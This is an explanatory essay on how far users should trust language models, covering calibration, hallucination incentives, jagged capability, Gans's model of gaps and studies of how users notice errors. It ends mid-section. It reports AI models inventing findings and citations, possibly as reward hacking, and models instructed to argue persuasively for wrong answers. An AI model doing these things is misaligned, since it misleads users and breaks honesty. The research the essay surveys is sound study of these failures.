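# How far to trust a language model after both good and bad experiences

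## What it means to trust a language model to the right degree

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a request. It predicts which words are likely to come next, having been trained on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to write code, draft letters, look up facts and summarise documents. A model may solve a problem its user could not and, an hour later, give a wrong answer in the same confident tone. Regular users therefore have to decide how far to trust a model, and for which tasks.

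In a hypothetical but ordinary week, a doctoral student in ecology uses the same chatbot three times. On Monday she pastes in an analysis script that silently drops some of her field sites, a problem she has already spent two days on. The chatbot points to a line that joins two tables with differently formatted dates, and changing that line brings the sites back. On Wednesday it drafts a letter asking a landowner for access to a marsh, and she sends it after changing two words. On Friday she asks what a certain paper on wading birds found, and it replies that breeding success fell by 31% on grazed plots. The paper has no grazed plots in it, which she knows because she presented it to her research group in the spring.

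Friday's error should worry her a good deal about the model's summaries of papers she has never opened, but hardly at all about the bug fix, which works. The three results concern different tasks, and she found out about them in different ways: the script ran, the letter pleased her, and she caught the false finding only because she happened to know the paper. If she decides that Monday showed the model's real quality and Friday was a slip, or that a program which invents data is unfit for any serious work, she throws out most of what she learned that week.

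### Reliability, trust and reliance

A model's *reliability* is how often its output is right on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. A *kind of task* is a group of requests similar enough that success on some is evidence about the rest. The conditions matter as much as the task. For example, the same model may summarise a paper far more reliably when given the full text than when given only the title.

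*Trust* is a person's belief about that reliability, and *reliance* is acting on a model's output, whatever one believes about it. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed research on how people use autopilots, navigation systems and factory controls, and found that researchers used "trust" to mean beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Lee and See arranged these in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They defined trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake, and reliance as the behaviour. Trust as defined here is narrower and comes one link earlier in their chain, but a user can check a belief such as "right nine times in ten" by counting correct answers.

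People's use of a system does not always match their trust in it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. The student, by contrast, could have doubted the model's bug fix and run it anyway, because a bad fix would have been obvious within a minute.

People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the benefit of having them. Researchers call the first error misuse and the second disuse, and attribute them to trusting a machine more or less than its abilities justify.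 For language models, the corresponding terms are *over-reliance*, acting on wrong output, and *under-reliance*, rejecting correct output.

Over-reliance (acting on a wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one) are counted per output, and good judgement does not eliminate either. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on some task, and a user who knows this acts on everything it produces. She will over-rely on one output in twenty. She could avoid this by rejecting every output without checking it, but then she would reject nineteen right answers for every wrong one. A bad outcome is therefore weak evidence that somebody trusted badly. The sensible target is *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches the model's reliability on each task.

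Adjusting trust task by task is the demanding part. Lee and See call this functional specificity, meaning that a person's trust should follow the capabilities of particular functions and modes rather than the system as a whole. They add temporal specificity, meaning that trust should also change when the situation changes what the system can do. An autopilot has named modes, but a chatbot takes requests about bugs, letters and wading birds through one text box, so the user has to draw the boundaries between tasks herself. Language models also often do well on some tasks and fail at others that look easier.

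### Calibration and discrimination

A person's trust in a model's answers can be good in two separate ways. It has good *calibration* if about 80% of the answers the person thinks are 80% likely to be right are right, and likewise at other levels. It has good *discrimination* if right answers get more trust than wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes this distinction for a model's confidence in its own answers, and the same calculations apply to a person's trust in them. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer ranks above a randomly picked wrong one. AUROC is 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance.

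Suppose three people judge the same ten answers before anyone looks up the truth. Eight of the answers are right.

| | Trust in the eight right answers | Trust in the two wrong answers | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% in each | 80% in each | Exact | None (0.5) |
| Ben | 95% in each | 90% in each | Poor | Perfect (1) |
| Chloe | 100% in five, 60% in three | 60% in each | Exact | Good (0.81) |

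Ana knows that about two in every ten of the model's answers are wrong, which is enough for her to decide whether to use it for this work at all, but she has no idea which ones. Ben ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so he would catch both errors if he checked the two answers he trusts least. But he has little reason to check, because he gives those two, and only those two, a 90% chance of being right, and most people would use an answer without checking it at that level.

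Chloe is certain that five of a language model's ten answers are right, and all five are. She gives each of the other five a 60% chance of being right, and three of them are. Her confidence matches the results in both groups, and she can find the two errors by checking five answers instead of ten.

The Brier score, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also describe, rolls the two virtues into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Ana scores 0.160, Ben 0.164 and Chloe 0.120. The score barely tells Ana from Ben, although one cannot find the errors and the other does not expect any, so it is worth looking at calibration and discrimination separately before combining them. (Ten answers are enough to illustrate the difference and far too few to measure it. A model that is right 80% of the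 time in the long run gets exactly eight out of ten only about 30% of the time.)

Lee and See use a related term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust varies with a machine's capability. Someone with poor resolution barely adjusts her trust when the machine gets much better or much worse. The student's trouble, though, was with discrimination, which concerns single answers rather than levels of capability. She might have known that the model gets some summaries wrong, but she could tell that Friday's reply was one of them only because she remembered the paper.

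### Why models make confident errors

Friday's reply was a *confident error*, a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. The model could have *abstained*, that is, declined to answer or replied "I don't know." The best-known explanation of why models so often answer anyway comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model produces as if it were fact.

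Their account starts with pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling mistakes disappear because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the text mentions it once or never, a model that imitates the text well will still complete "she was born on" with some date, probably a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised case in which the training text contains no errors. They treat the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, and show that its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes. This implies that if 20% of arbitrary facts such as birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong.

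Later training should correct this, and partly does. But developers choose between models by their test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, a guess would earn *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of one point, guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

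OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, compares two models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, adds a trial on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Both errors and accuracy fell in all four models. GPT-5 dropped from 49% correct to 42%, which would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard, but with one point off for each error its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.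 The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. Models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but still far too little. With three points off for each error and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

That trial shows what the tests reward, but evidence that the reward made the models overconfident has to come from training itself. OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison of one large model, GPT-4, and Kalai and colleagues reprint it. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that adjusts a model by rewarding some answers over others. The comparison does not show which feature of the reward caused the decline, and the experiments that address this more directly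 use much smaller models. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the reward directly, in which rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five small open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Errors to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. In the most extreme pair, near-certain answers were right about 97% of the time before post-training and about 74% after, based on Huang and colleagues' counts. Users do not normally see these internal probabilities, and the results do not establish how much more common such errors would become in the largest commercial systems.

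Rarity doesn't easily explain why models so often invent scholarly references, since papers are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested another possibility, that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Across twelve open models and 900 questions, asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones in post-trained models but not in their base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. But the reward theory also predicted that the increase after post-training would be larger on questions where the incentive to invent was strongest, and it was not. The models may also just have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly,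 but not proven".

Ignorance, too, is only part of the explanation. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how ten small open models internally process questions with no supported answer. The models' internal signals separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components that favour answering acted in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small program trained on these signals chose between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models' own internal preference did, so the models contain some useful warning information that their answers don't convey to the user.

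## Why one overall verdict, good or bad, misdescribes a language model

A language model's reliability differs greatly between kinds of task. These differences are hard to see from outside, because two tasks that look alike to a person may be very different for the model. Users have to decide about particular tasks, such as whether to run a script or cite a paper. If they rely on one overall verdict, they will trust the model equally on every task, and they will get some decisions wrong if the differences are big enough to change what they should do. The ecology student would have had this problem after judging the chatbot as a whole by either Monday's bug fix or Friday's invented finding.

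The argument against a single verdict fails if a model's accuracy varies little between tasks. If a model were right between 88% and 92% of the time on every kind of task, "right nine times in ten" would describe it well enough.

### The consultant experiment

A model's performance is *jagged* when it does well on some tasks and fails at others that look similar or easier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the word. The best-known evidence of jagged performance in professional work comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that appeared in September 2023 and was published in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. The researchers measured the baseline performance of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction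 to writing prompts.

The consultants were given either product innovation work, which involved coming up with ideas, analysing a market and writing persuasively, or a brand strategy case, which required reconciling a spreadsheet with clues buried in interview notes. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) summarises the results. On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and only 60% for those who also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to adopt its wrong conclusion.

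Any single rule for all its consultants would have hurt a firm's work. Requiring GPT-4 would have lowered accuracy by 14 to 24 percentage points on work like the brand case, and forbidding it would have made product work slower and worse. The consultants were experienced and the tasks were close to their daily jobs, but they still did not notice when GPT-4 was misleading them.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures don't indicate how well a current model would do on the same case. We also can't tell from two assignments how often consultants meet each kind. But the experiment does establish that one tool can have opposite effects of this size within one profession without its users noticing.

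### Where uneven ability comes from

A much smaller model shows the same pattern in a setting where its cause is easy to trace. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a model with the same design as ChatGPT's to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. After training on text of a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, the model solved 99.9% of 3,000 boards it had not seen.

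The model failed on a sliding-tile puzzle that was one move from finished. It also failed on one that was already solved, making a few moves and then trying to slide a tile that could not move. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably contain none. The 99.9% is accurate for random boards, but that average includes almost no easy ones. Someone who started with easy boards would therefore think the model useless, while someone who started with scrambled ones would think it had mastered the game.

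Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, offer a similar explanation for large commercial models. They asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading models of late 2025, for a web page for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but none could reliably produce the page from a single request, most often because the endgames were invalid. A novice programmer might struggle with the dragging but would at least check the endgames. The researchers argue that models improve fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. Text records what people produce far better than how they monitor their own work, and developers also neglect these monitoring abilities in their tests, so the weakness often escapes notice. Their proposal to collect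 new kinds of data to repair the weakness would also test the explanation, but it has not yet been carried out.

Missing data may not be the whole cause. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, had small networks play an artificial game whose correct answers could be calculated exactly. Each round presented a board with four weights in five slots, and the network had to give the odds for the next board's category. The right odds depended on the total in one slot and on earlier rounds. In ordinary play, the networks' average error was below 0.0003 bits, against a pass mark of 0.01. On sequences constructed to test them, their odds were off by as much as 0.25, the whole difference between the game's two sets of correct odds.

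The networks had learned the underlying arithmetic only where the game required it. Tsiokos could recover the total in the slot that mattered from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the totals in the other slots only 5–10% of the time. Feeding the learned totals directly into the prediction cut the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17, but even exact totals left some failures. A network can therefore contain what it needs for an answer and still get the answer wrong. Tsiokos acknowledges that it is an open question whether this holds for systems thousands of times larger.

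### What a dismissal and an endorsement each get right

Some people conclude from failures like these that the whole technology is unfit for the purpose. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, Lefkowitz (2026) calls it a universally acknowledged truth that "AIs cannot reliably provide information." As proof, Lefkowitz cites the small print under every chatbot, such as ChatGPT's "Check important info", and asks how anyone is supposed to know which information is important.

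That complaint is fair. A warning under every answer doesn't show users which answers are wrong, and the product's advertised savings leave out the time spent checking. But "can make mistakes" is true both of a model that errs once in a thousand answers and of one that errs in six out of ten. "Providing information" also covers both restating a pasted document and recalling an obscure paper from its title. Lefkowitz also asks for a tick box beside each claim and original quotations above any summary. These are good ideas, but they are worth building only if enough of the claims are true.

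Blanket approval can become a policy, as in the organisations Gans (2026) mentions in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that adopt AI on a "use it by default" basis. Average test scores can encourage such policies, and Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* that public rankings of models influence what organisations buy. Default use can be reasonable, because nobody can deliberate over every request, and using a tool for everything is better than never using it if its errors are rare and minor enough. Gans works out how rare and how minor they have to be.

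### Gans's model of a tool with gaps

Gans pictures all the tasks that a user might bring as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. At some of these points the model has the correct answer. The known points lie scattered at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. Between two of them the model has to interpolate, that is, draw a straight line from one known answer to the next. The truth may wander off that line. Gans assumes that it follows Brownian motion, a random path on which two answers are likely to differ more the further apart the tasks are. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is then

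*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle. Its average over the whole gap is *X*/6, so long gaps are worse in proportion to their length.

With points scattered in this way, the average gap has length 1/λ. But a task placed at random on the line is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. Gap lengths have the density λe^(−λx). Weighting this density by *x* and rescaling gives λ²xe^(−λx), which has a mean of 2/λ. The gap around a random task is therefore, on average, twice as long as the average gap. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The same thing happens at a bus stop, where someone who turns up at random is more likely to arrive during a long interval between buses than during a short one.

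Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge made of two repeating spans, one of 2 metres and one of 8. An engineer who lists the spans finds an average of 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can accept an average of up to 6 metres, she will cross a bridge she should refuse if she relies on the engineer's figure.

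The discrepancy grows as the gaps become more uneven. The experienced average is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, so the factor is 1.36. The factor is 1 for evenly spaced points and 2 for randomly scattered ones.

To find out when the tool is worth using, Gans sets the payoff from using it on a task at 1 − (squared error)/*q*, and the payoff from doing without it at 0. The quantity *q* is the error at which the tool stops being worth using. It is large when mistakes are cheap or easy to spot, as in a brainstorm, and small for something like a drug dose. A user who cannot see the gaps has to decide once for all tasks. Her expected error is a sixth of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ), so her expected payoff is 1 − 1/(3λ*q*), and she should adopt the tool only if

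*q* ≥ 1/(3λ).

Anyone who reasons from the average gap of 1/λ will put the expected error at 1/(6λ) and adopt the tool too readily.

A user who can see the gaps does better than one who can't, because she uses the tool only where the expected error is below *q*, and so never where its expected payoff is negative. Some tasks always lie close to a known point, however sparse the points are, so she gains on average even when a user who can't see the gaps shouldn't use the tool at all. Gans's formulas give the following payoffs per task when *q* is 1/4.

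| Known points per unit (λ) | Use the tool for every task | Use it only where the expected error is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With one known point per unit, a user who relies on the tool for everything is worse off than one who never uses it. A user who sees the gaps does better than both by using it for about half her tasks. With four points per unit, seeing the gaps adds almost no benefit, because there are few tasks on which she would do better without the tool.

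The bottom row complicates one of Gans's conclusions. If a better model simply has more known points, doubling their density shortens the 2- and 8-metre spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. Gans takes this to help explain why surprising failures persist while test scores rise. But the walker who could accept 6 metres can now cross anywhere, so the relative unevenness no longer matters to her, although it would still matter to someone carrying something more fragile.

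Some evidence suggests that real progress has worked like this. Mineault and colleagues measure tasks by how long they take a human, and compare the length that models complete half the time with the length they complete 80% of the time. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the first length rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the second stayed at about a fifth of the first. Models became able to do far longer tasks, but the relative drop in reliability as tasks lengthened barely changed. This evidence concerns the length of tasks and not their kind, so it supports Gans's picture only by analogy.

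### Does the doubling apply to real tests and real users?

The doubling depends partly on the assumption that published tests count every gap once, however wide. The early language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE come close, since both give roughly equal weight to each of their component tasks. Other tests fit less well. BIG-bench averages over 204 tasks, deliberately including many unusual ones, and TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions on which people often repeat misconceptions. Both could easily make a model look worse than it is in everyday use. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' preferences on prompts the visitors write themselves, so it reflects what at least some people ask. Halving the apparent reliability of every published score would therefore be a mistake, and Gans does not suggest it. He recommends weighting the score for each subject by how often the subject comes up in practice,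 and reporting the spread between subjects alongside the average.

The other assumption, that users' tasks fall evenly along the line regardless of where the known points are, is doubtful. People write a lot about the things many people ask about, and models learn from what people write, so requests may well cluster where the known points are dense. If the walker spent 80% of her time on the short spans, her experienced average would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, and the engineer's 5 would be too pessimistic. For a specialist whose questions have few precedents, the error could equally be in the direction Gans describes, and by more than a factor of two. The paper derives the effect from its assumptions and does not measure it on records of use.

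The benefit of seeing the gaps does not depend on either assumption. Whatever the mix of tasks, using the tool only where it helps gives average results at least as good as always or never using it, and better results if it helps on some tasks and harms on others, as it did on the consultants' assignments. This calculation leaves out the effort of finding the gaps.

### The case for a single verdict

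Defenders of a single verdict can point to strong evidence that a model which beats its rivals at one thing usually beats them at most things. Zhu analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (a model at a particular setting) on twelve benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. The average of a configuration's other scores also predicted 77% of the variation on a benchmark of professional or multi-step work that Zhu had left out. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar dimension that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one that accounts for 90% among 19. The pattern is hard to dismiss, although the two larger analyses are not independent, because both use data from the testing firm Artificial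 Analysis.

However, these figures describe differences between models, while a user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know how a model's performance differs between tasks. Suppose three models score 90%, 92% and 94% at debugging, and 30%, 40% and 50% at recalling citations. They rank in the same order on both tasks, and one dimension explains all the variation between them, yet all three are good at debugging and bad at citations. Zhu, following normal practice, rescales each benchmark to the same average and spread before the analysis, which would remove a gap like the one between 90% and 30%. A measure of general ability can therefore help someone choose a model, but it doesn't show which tasks that model can do.

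Even for choosing a model, a single score leaves out some information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale that predicts their scores well, but acknowledges that one model may be better at code and another at images. It cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second dimension, "Claudiness", on which models score highly if they are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. *Frontier Lag* (2026) repeats a warning from the research group Epoch AI that specialised models may score low on Epoch's general index but be very capable in their own field. In Zhu's data, describing models along several dimensions instead of one raised the share of variation predicted from 77% to 81% with the statistical methods that fitted best. With other methods, one dimension predicted better, so the loss from using one number to compare models appears modest.

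What the benchmarks leave out also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong common dimension partly as a defect of current tests, many of which measure the same thing. The puzzle-solving model would have looked excellent on every test made from random boards, however many were used.

A more practical defence of a single verdict is that one cautious rule is safer than a set of fine distinctions when mistakes are serious. Grawitch (2026), in *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right*, discusses a review in which AI systems diagnosed patients about as well, on average, as doctors still in training. That may be good enough for a simple complaint with little at stake, but not for a complicated case in which one missed detail could be disastrous. Grawitch points out that the average does not show how well the systems do on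 either kind of case.

A rule such as "never act on an unchecked answer about medication" is sensible and consistent with everything above. It is a rule about reliance, so a person can follow it while believing that the model is usually right about medication. In Gans's terms, it reflects a small *q*, not a small λ. It becomes a blanket verdict only when someone extends it to tasks where mistakes do little harm, or forgets that the alternative to the model can also be wrong. On the brand case, consultants working without AI got 15.5% of their answers wrong.

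The hardest objection to answer is that keeping many separate judgements takes effort. Gans agrees that learning where a tool works is slow when tasks vary in many ways and reliability differs sharply between similar tasks. A user with a few dozen results can't learn in detail where a tool is reliable, but she doesn't need to. The table suggests that the effort is most worthwhile when a tool is neither clearly good enough nor clearly hopeless for the stakes involved, and that it can stop once the tool is good enough almost everywhere. A handful of judgements about the tasks she repeats every week would cover much of her use. For a one-off request, she has to rely on her judgement of the most similar task she has tried, and how far she can do that depends on how alike the two tasks are.

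An overall verdict on a model can also limit what a person later learns about it. Gans describes an "abstention trap", in which users keep to tasks they already consider safe and so never discover that the tool has improved at others. Total dismissal is the extreme case, since a person who never uses the model sees no new results from it. Total approval can leave someone knowing almost as little if it leads them to stop checking the model's work.

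### Why "it is mixed" is not enough

Language models are good at some tasks and bad at others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their capabilities as "jagged" and as varying widely among tasks and contexts. That is correct as a description of the whole field, but a user cannot act on it until somebody specifies which tasks models do well and which they do badly.

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of a user's requests, which divide equally into ten kinds. The first is right 70% of the time on every kind. The second is always right on seven kinds and always wrong on the other three. "Mixed" and "70%" describe both models, but the user would have to check everything important from the first. With the second, she could stop checking the seven kinds it gets right and do the other three herself.

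*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes a related point with a high jumper. Knowing that she has cleared 85% of all her attempts does little to predict her next one, but if we know that she clears any bar up to two metres and fails above that, we can predict that she will fail at three. This works because a bar's height captures everything that makes it difficult. Language models often lack such a scale, or at least one that people can read. The puzzle-solving model is like a jumper who clears two metres and trips over a bar at ankle height, so neither its overall success rate nor the hardest task it can do is enough to predict how it will do on the next task.

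A useful judgement specifies the kind of task, the conditions and how often the model succeeds or fails. The ecology student might write down that the chatbot found the fault in 18 of 20 scripts when she included the error messages, and that it invented findings for 6 of 15 papers when she gave it only the title. She may have to revise both figures after another month of use, but for now she knows to paste in a paper's text rather than only its title.

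## Finding out which past answers were right

The ecology student's figures, 18 faults found in 20 scripts and invented findings for 6 of 15 papers, are useful only if she correctly judged which answers were right. She could check the scripts by rerunning the analysis and looking at the output, but to check the summaries she had to open all 15 papers, including the nine that the chatbot had summarised properly. Few people do that, and most judge a chatbot by the errors they noticed and remember, which can be a small and unrepresentative share of the errors it made.

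### Which errors people notice

*Feedback* means learning from a source other than the model whether its answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why users often don't get it. People mostly ask a model about things they don't already know, which makes its mistakes hard for them to spot. Advice about money or diet may take months to prove good or bad. A job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's advice, and some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

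A real case closely resembles the student's invented bird finding. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading in the summary that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a study of poetry workshops about environmental change that did not look at memory. The summary was well written, and the exact percentage made it look checked. Illingworth could not have spotted the error in somebody else's paper.

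Uneven noticing can make a model look better than it is, and it can also make the model look more reliable at one kind of task than another when it isn't. Suppose the student's chatbot gets 10 of 50 coding answers wrong and 10 of 50 answers about the literature wrong. Faulty code often crashes or gives absurd output, so she notices nine of the coding errors. She notices only two of the literature errors, both in papers she knows well. Judging by the errors she noticed, the chatbot is right 82% of the time on code and 96% on the literature, when the true figure for both is 80%. She will therefore check its code carefully but quote its summaries without opening the papers.

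Surveys can't easily measure how many errors go unnoticed, because people can't report errors they missed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of ChatGPT and similar tools. Of the 187 who used such tools, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. The 18% could include both people whose chatbot had never misled them and people who had believed all its errors. One of the unsure participants wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

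The participants' checking habits would also have skewed which errors they found. About half (51%) checked answers selectively, 38% said they always checked, and 11% never did. "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", one wrote. Someone who checks this way will rarely find errors in answers that look fine. Among those who had met hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, so fluent and plausible errors are probably missing from many of their accounts.

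Encountering hallucinations left trust unchanged for 49% of participants, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Ryser and colleagues conclude that users adjusted their trust to the situation rather than simply losing it, and many participants described being more careful when more was at stake. But the survey did not measure how often the participants' chatbots were right, so it cannot show whether the adjusted trust was any more accurate. Some participants said they verified everything but also admitted to relying on summaries uncritically. Others seem to have lost trust only when the survey itself showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure. The example provided no new information about those answers, but the participant had no record of which ones had been right.

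Better models may make this harder. Illingworth reports that invented references have almost disappeared in everyday use, and that when mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them. That is one person's experience, but someone whose last thirty checks found no errors could easily skip the next one.

### Impressions and written records

A user also has to remember good and bad results in proportion to how often they happened. The student will remember Monday's bug fix because it ended two days of frustration, and Friday's reply because the finding was so plainly invented. She will probably forget the letter, along with dozens of routine requests that went well or slightly badly. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It can make an estimate of the model's reliability too high or too low,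 so two people with identical results could end up as an enthusiast and a sceptic.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared people's impressions of AI tools with what they had written down at the time, although it studied speed, not correctness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

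Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task, and their overall impression contradicted their own notes. The researchers could not have detected the slowdown from these notes alone, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. They could make the comparison only because they had assigned the tasks at random.

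The slowdown itself is uncertain and probably out of date. The study had so few programmers that plausible values ranged from 2% to 39%, and the participants knew their projects unusually well. In a note about how to present the result, METR (2025) judged that the gap between belief and measurement had stronger evidence than the slowdown and was more likely to appear in other settings.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though the uncertainty ranges for both figures included no effect. METR considers the data weak and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without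 AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI would have helped most.

METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task: speeding up a script that trains a model. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot compares the two models with each other, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI.

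Today's tools probably save programmers time, but there is little evidence that people have become better at judging how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also examined seven people who, on two or more questions, had reported that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had both asked people about such gains and measured the gains in the same group.

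### Four experiments on learning from an adviser's record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to an AI adviser's record of right and wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. The students in the first two experiments averaged 49% correct, about the same as guessing.

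Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after every question, and others never did.

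The last three columns of the table show the percentage of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the final conversation, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

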